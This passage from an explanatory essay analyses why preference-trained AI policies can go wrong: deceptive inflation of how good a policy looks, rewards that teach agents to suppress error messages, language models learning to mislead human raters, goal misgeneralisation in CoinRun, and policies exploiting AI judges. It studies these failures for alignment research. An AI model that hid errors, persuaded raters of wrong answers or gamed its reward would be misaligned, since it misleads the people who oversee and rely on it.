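where the last two terms are the average amounts by which raters overrate and underrate what the policy does. Suppose that the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look the best. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one then raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. This is possible only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, and it is what happens in the table, where overestimation rises from 0 to 1.75. They call the second *overjustification*, in which a policy sacrifices true value to make its merits visible. A student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which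 leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs, but some ambiguity might remain (Theorem 5.2). For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If raters think the two cases are equally likely, their choices determine only the average value of success across them. Values of 12 with suppression and 0 without it fit as well as 6 for both, just as the labels in the correctness and polish example determined only the sum of the weights. A reward that assigns 12 to success with suppression could lead the policy to hide errors even though the developer's model of the raters is perfect.

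In another of the paper's examples, the ambiguity disappears and the comparisons determine the true values. Across four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. The method is still far from practical, because nobody can write down what a rater believes about every detail of a complicated task.

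There is some experimental evidence for this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on an oracle reward that is always correct. With the oracle reward, correctness increased, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect reward. This suggests that the model learned to persuade people of wrong answers because of flaws in the reward, not because of optimisation itself. The question-answering results are less clear, because the oracle reward there ignored the quality of explanations. The explanations were often unconvincing, so many people answered that they were unsure.

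### When the reward is right but the policy learns another goal

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal even when its training reward is correct, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still ran to the end and often passed the coin on the way.

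Counting collected coins can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, a similar agent collected the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding hazards.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested for this by scoring policies on a proxy goal that was not used in training. In levels where the proxy and the true goal conflicted, the policies were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy.

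Tien and colleagues point out that research on goal misgeneralisation assumes the true reward is available throughout training, whereas in preference learning the reward itself may be wrong. A developer can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a wrong reward by scoring the bad behavior with the training reward. In CoinRun, running past the coin scores zero, so the reward is not at fault. In the robot feeding task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the reward was wrong.

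The two problems also have different remedies. Training the CoinRun agent on more varied levels will correct it without changing the reward. If the reward model puts too much weight on polish, training on more varied prompts gives the policy more chances to exploit the mistake. Correcting the reward model requires new information about what people want. Both problems can occur in the same system, since a policy might learn a poor proxy for a reward that was already wrong.

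### "This is just ordinary generalisation error"

One objection is that a reward model that overrates polish is making the same kind of mistake as an image classifier that relies on the background, and that calling it an alignment problem adds nothing. Every learned model makes mistakes on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers have studied such mistakes for decades, and larger models and broader datasets have reduced many of them.

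*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a strict subset of generalisation failures, in which the system remains competent. In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck.

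Training a policy on a reward model also amplifies the model's errors, because the policy becomes more likely to produce responses that the model overrates. A classifier's errors, by contrast, affect only the inputs that happen to trigger them.

Critics are right that not every such failure is alarming. A policy that pads its answers wastes people's time, and developers can treat that as an ordinary quality problem. The stakes depend on how much the policy can do and how much people lose when it gets the tradeoff wrong.

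### "Perfect correlation is rare"

Large datasets contain exceptions to almost any correlation, and a few exceptions can be enough to steer training toward the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior in the altered levels. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting protective shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps experienced some periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly as intended.

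Exceptions don't always help so quickly. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze whose goal was always in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the goal could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large. Chen and colleagues designed three tasks in which a misleading cue was right in 90% of training environments. In one, the agent had to cross a row of lava to reach a goal that was usually in the same place. The standard method earned an average return of 3.5 on this task, compared with 7.2 for their own method.

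The more serious reply is that raters may mislabel the exceptions, because a response that looks better than it is can fool them. This could not happen in CoinRun, where the labels for the 2% of levels that were exceptions came from the true reward, so all of them counted towards the right goal. The objection is therefore convincing for factors that raters can easily see, such as length, but much less so for flaws they tend to miss.

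### "KL penalties keep the policy near the data"

The earlier calculation supports this objection by showing that if factors are normally distributed and the labels come from the starting policy, the penalty makes the loss from an unidentified tradeoff small or zero. But that result doesn't hold in general. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with low average error can still lead to high regret, and that similar problems persist when developers regularise the policy.

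The penalty also restricts the policy only on the training prompts, and users' later requests may differ from those. It limits improvement as well as harm. A developer who wants a system to do things that the starting policy almost never does has to let it move away from that policy, to where the labels are least informative. A strong penalty is therefore a sensible precaution for modest changes in style, but it is less useful when training is meant to produce new abilities.

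### "New labels arrive during training"

Developers can keep collecting preference data as the policy changes. When the policy begins to exploit a wrong tradeoff, raters can label its latest responses, and developers can use those labels to correct the reward, as in the earlier example of rare answers that are polished but wrong.

This works only if the correction comes before the damage is done. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learns continuously while earning reward for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few remain. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement helped. Once skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction, and no later feedback could bring them back.

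Raters also have to recognise the problem when they see it, and several methods aim to help them. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling uses reward models, ultimately based on human judgement, to help supervise other reward models. Process reward models score individual steps of reasoning instead of only the final result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, and that most of the evidence for process reward models comes from mathematics and code, where people or programs can often verify a step. It concludes that it is too early to rank these methods for agents doing open-ended work.

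Replacing the raters with AI judges introduces other problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes judges that rewarded responses containing only punctuation, and warns that when a policy judges its own work, the policy and the judge may adapt to the same errors.

Fresh labels are probably the best practical defence when mistakes are visible and reversible. They protect much less against a harmful action that cannot be undone or a false report that nobody recognises as false.

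### "Large pretrained models already share human tradeoffs"

Preference training starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. That model's representations probably distinguish a correct answer from a polished one, and the writing contains many examples of people weighing one against the other. Where the labels don't settle a tradeoff, the model may therefore settle it much as a person would. Christiano and colleagues thought the direct translator was plausible for a related reason, since it uses an understanding that the network already has.

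Experiments by Christian and colleagues offer some support for this optimism. The Gemma reward model scored "Love" highest and the Llama reward model scored "Freedom" highest, and many people would give either answer. But the two models learned from the same raters, so at least one must rank these words differently from those raters. Human tradeoffs vary widely, and pretraining doesn't necessarily favor the one a developer intends.

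Pretraining also teaches a model a lot about people's mistaken beliefs. For a network that predicts human writing well, predicting a person's verdict may be as easy as working out whether that verdict is right. The objection is therefore strongest for everyday tradeoffs that people often discuss, such as how much detail an explanation needs. It is weak where what looks good differs from what is good, because human writing contains both truths and convincing mistakes.

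### "People have no determinate tradeoff to identify"

If people don't have a single true tradeoff, failing to find one is not a flaw in the reward model. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that rewards learned from many people's choices describe an average user who may not exist. In her example, 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats, so a policy that always picks the higher-scoring answer would be direct with everyone. The same person can also want different answers at different times, such as when making an urgent decision and when just curious.

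The inconsistency in the Chatbot Arena votes provides a little evidence for this view, but *Attention Limited Reward Learning* estimates that the best single set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison.

Disagreement about the right tradeoff doesn't make every tradeoff acceptable. Suppose reasonable people would give up between two and five points of truthfulness for one point of instruction following. Then there is no reason to call three correct rather than four. But if the two factors always rise together in the labelled pairs, the labels also fit a reward that weights truthfulness at 2 and instruction following at −1. This reward penalizes following instructions, so it falls outside the range anyone accepts.

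Learning a separate reward for each person would respect their differences, but it would make identification harder. Each user provides far fewer comparisons than a pool of raters, and those comparisons can have the same correlated factors. Gârbacea proposes combining personalisation with safety constraints that apply to everyone. A developer would still need labels marking responses that appear to satisfy a constraint but violate it.

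The objection is also weak when the question is factual. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A reporter that describes a stolen diamond as safe is wrong even if people disagree about how much the diamond is worth.

The objection does change what success means for matters of taste. These have no single correct reward, so a developer should ask how much each group of people loses under the learned reward.
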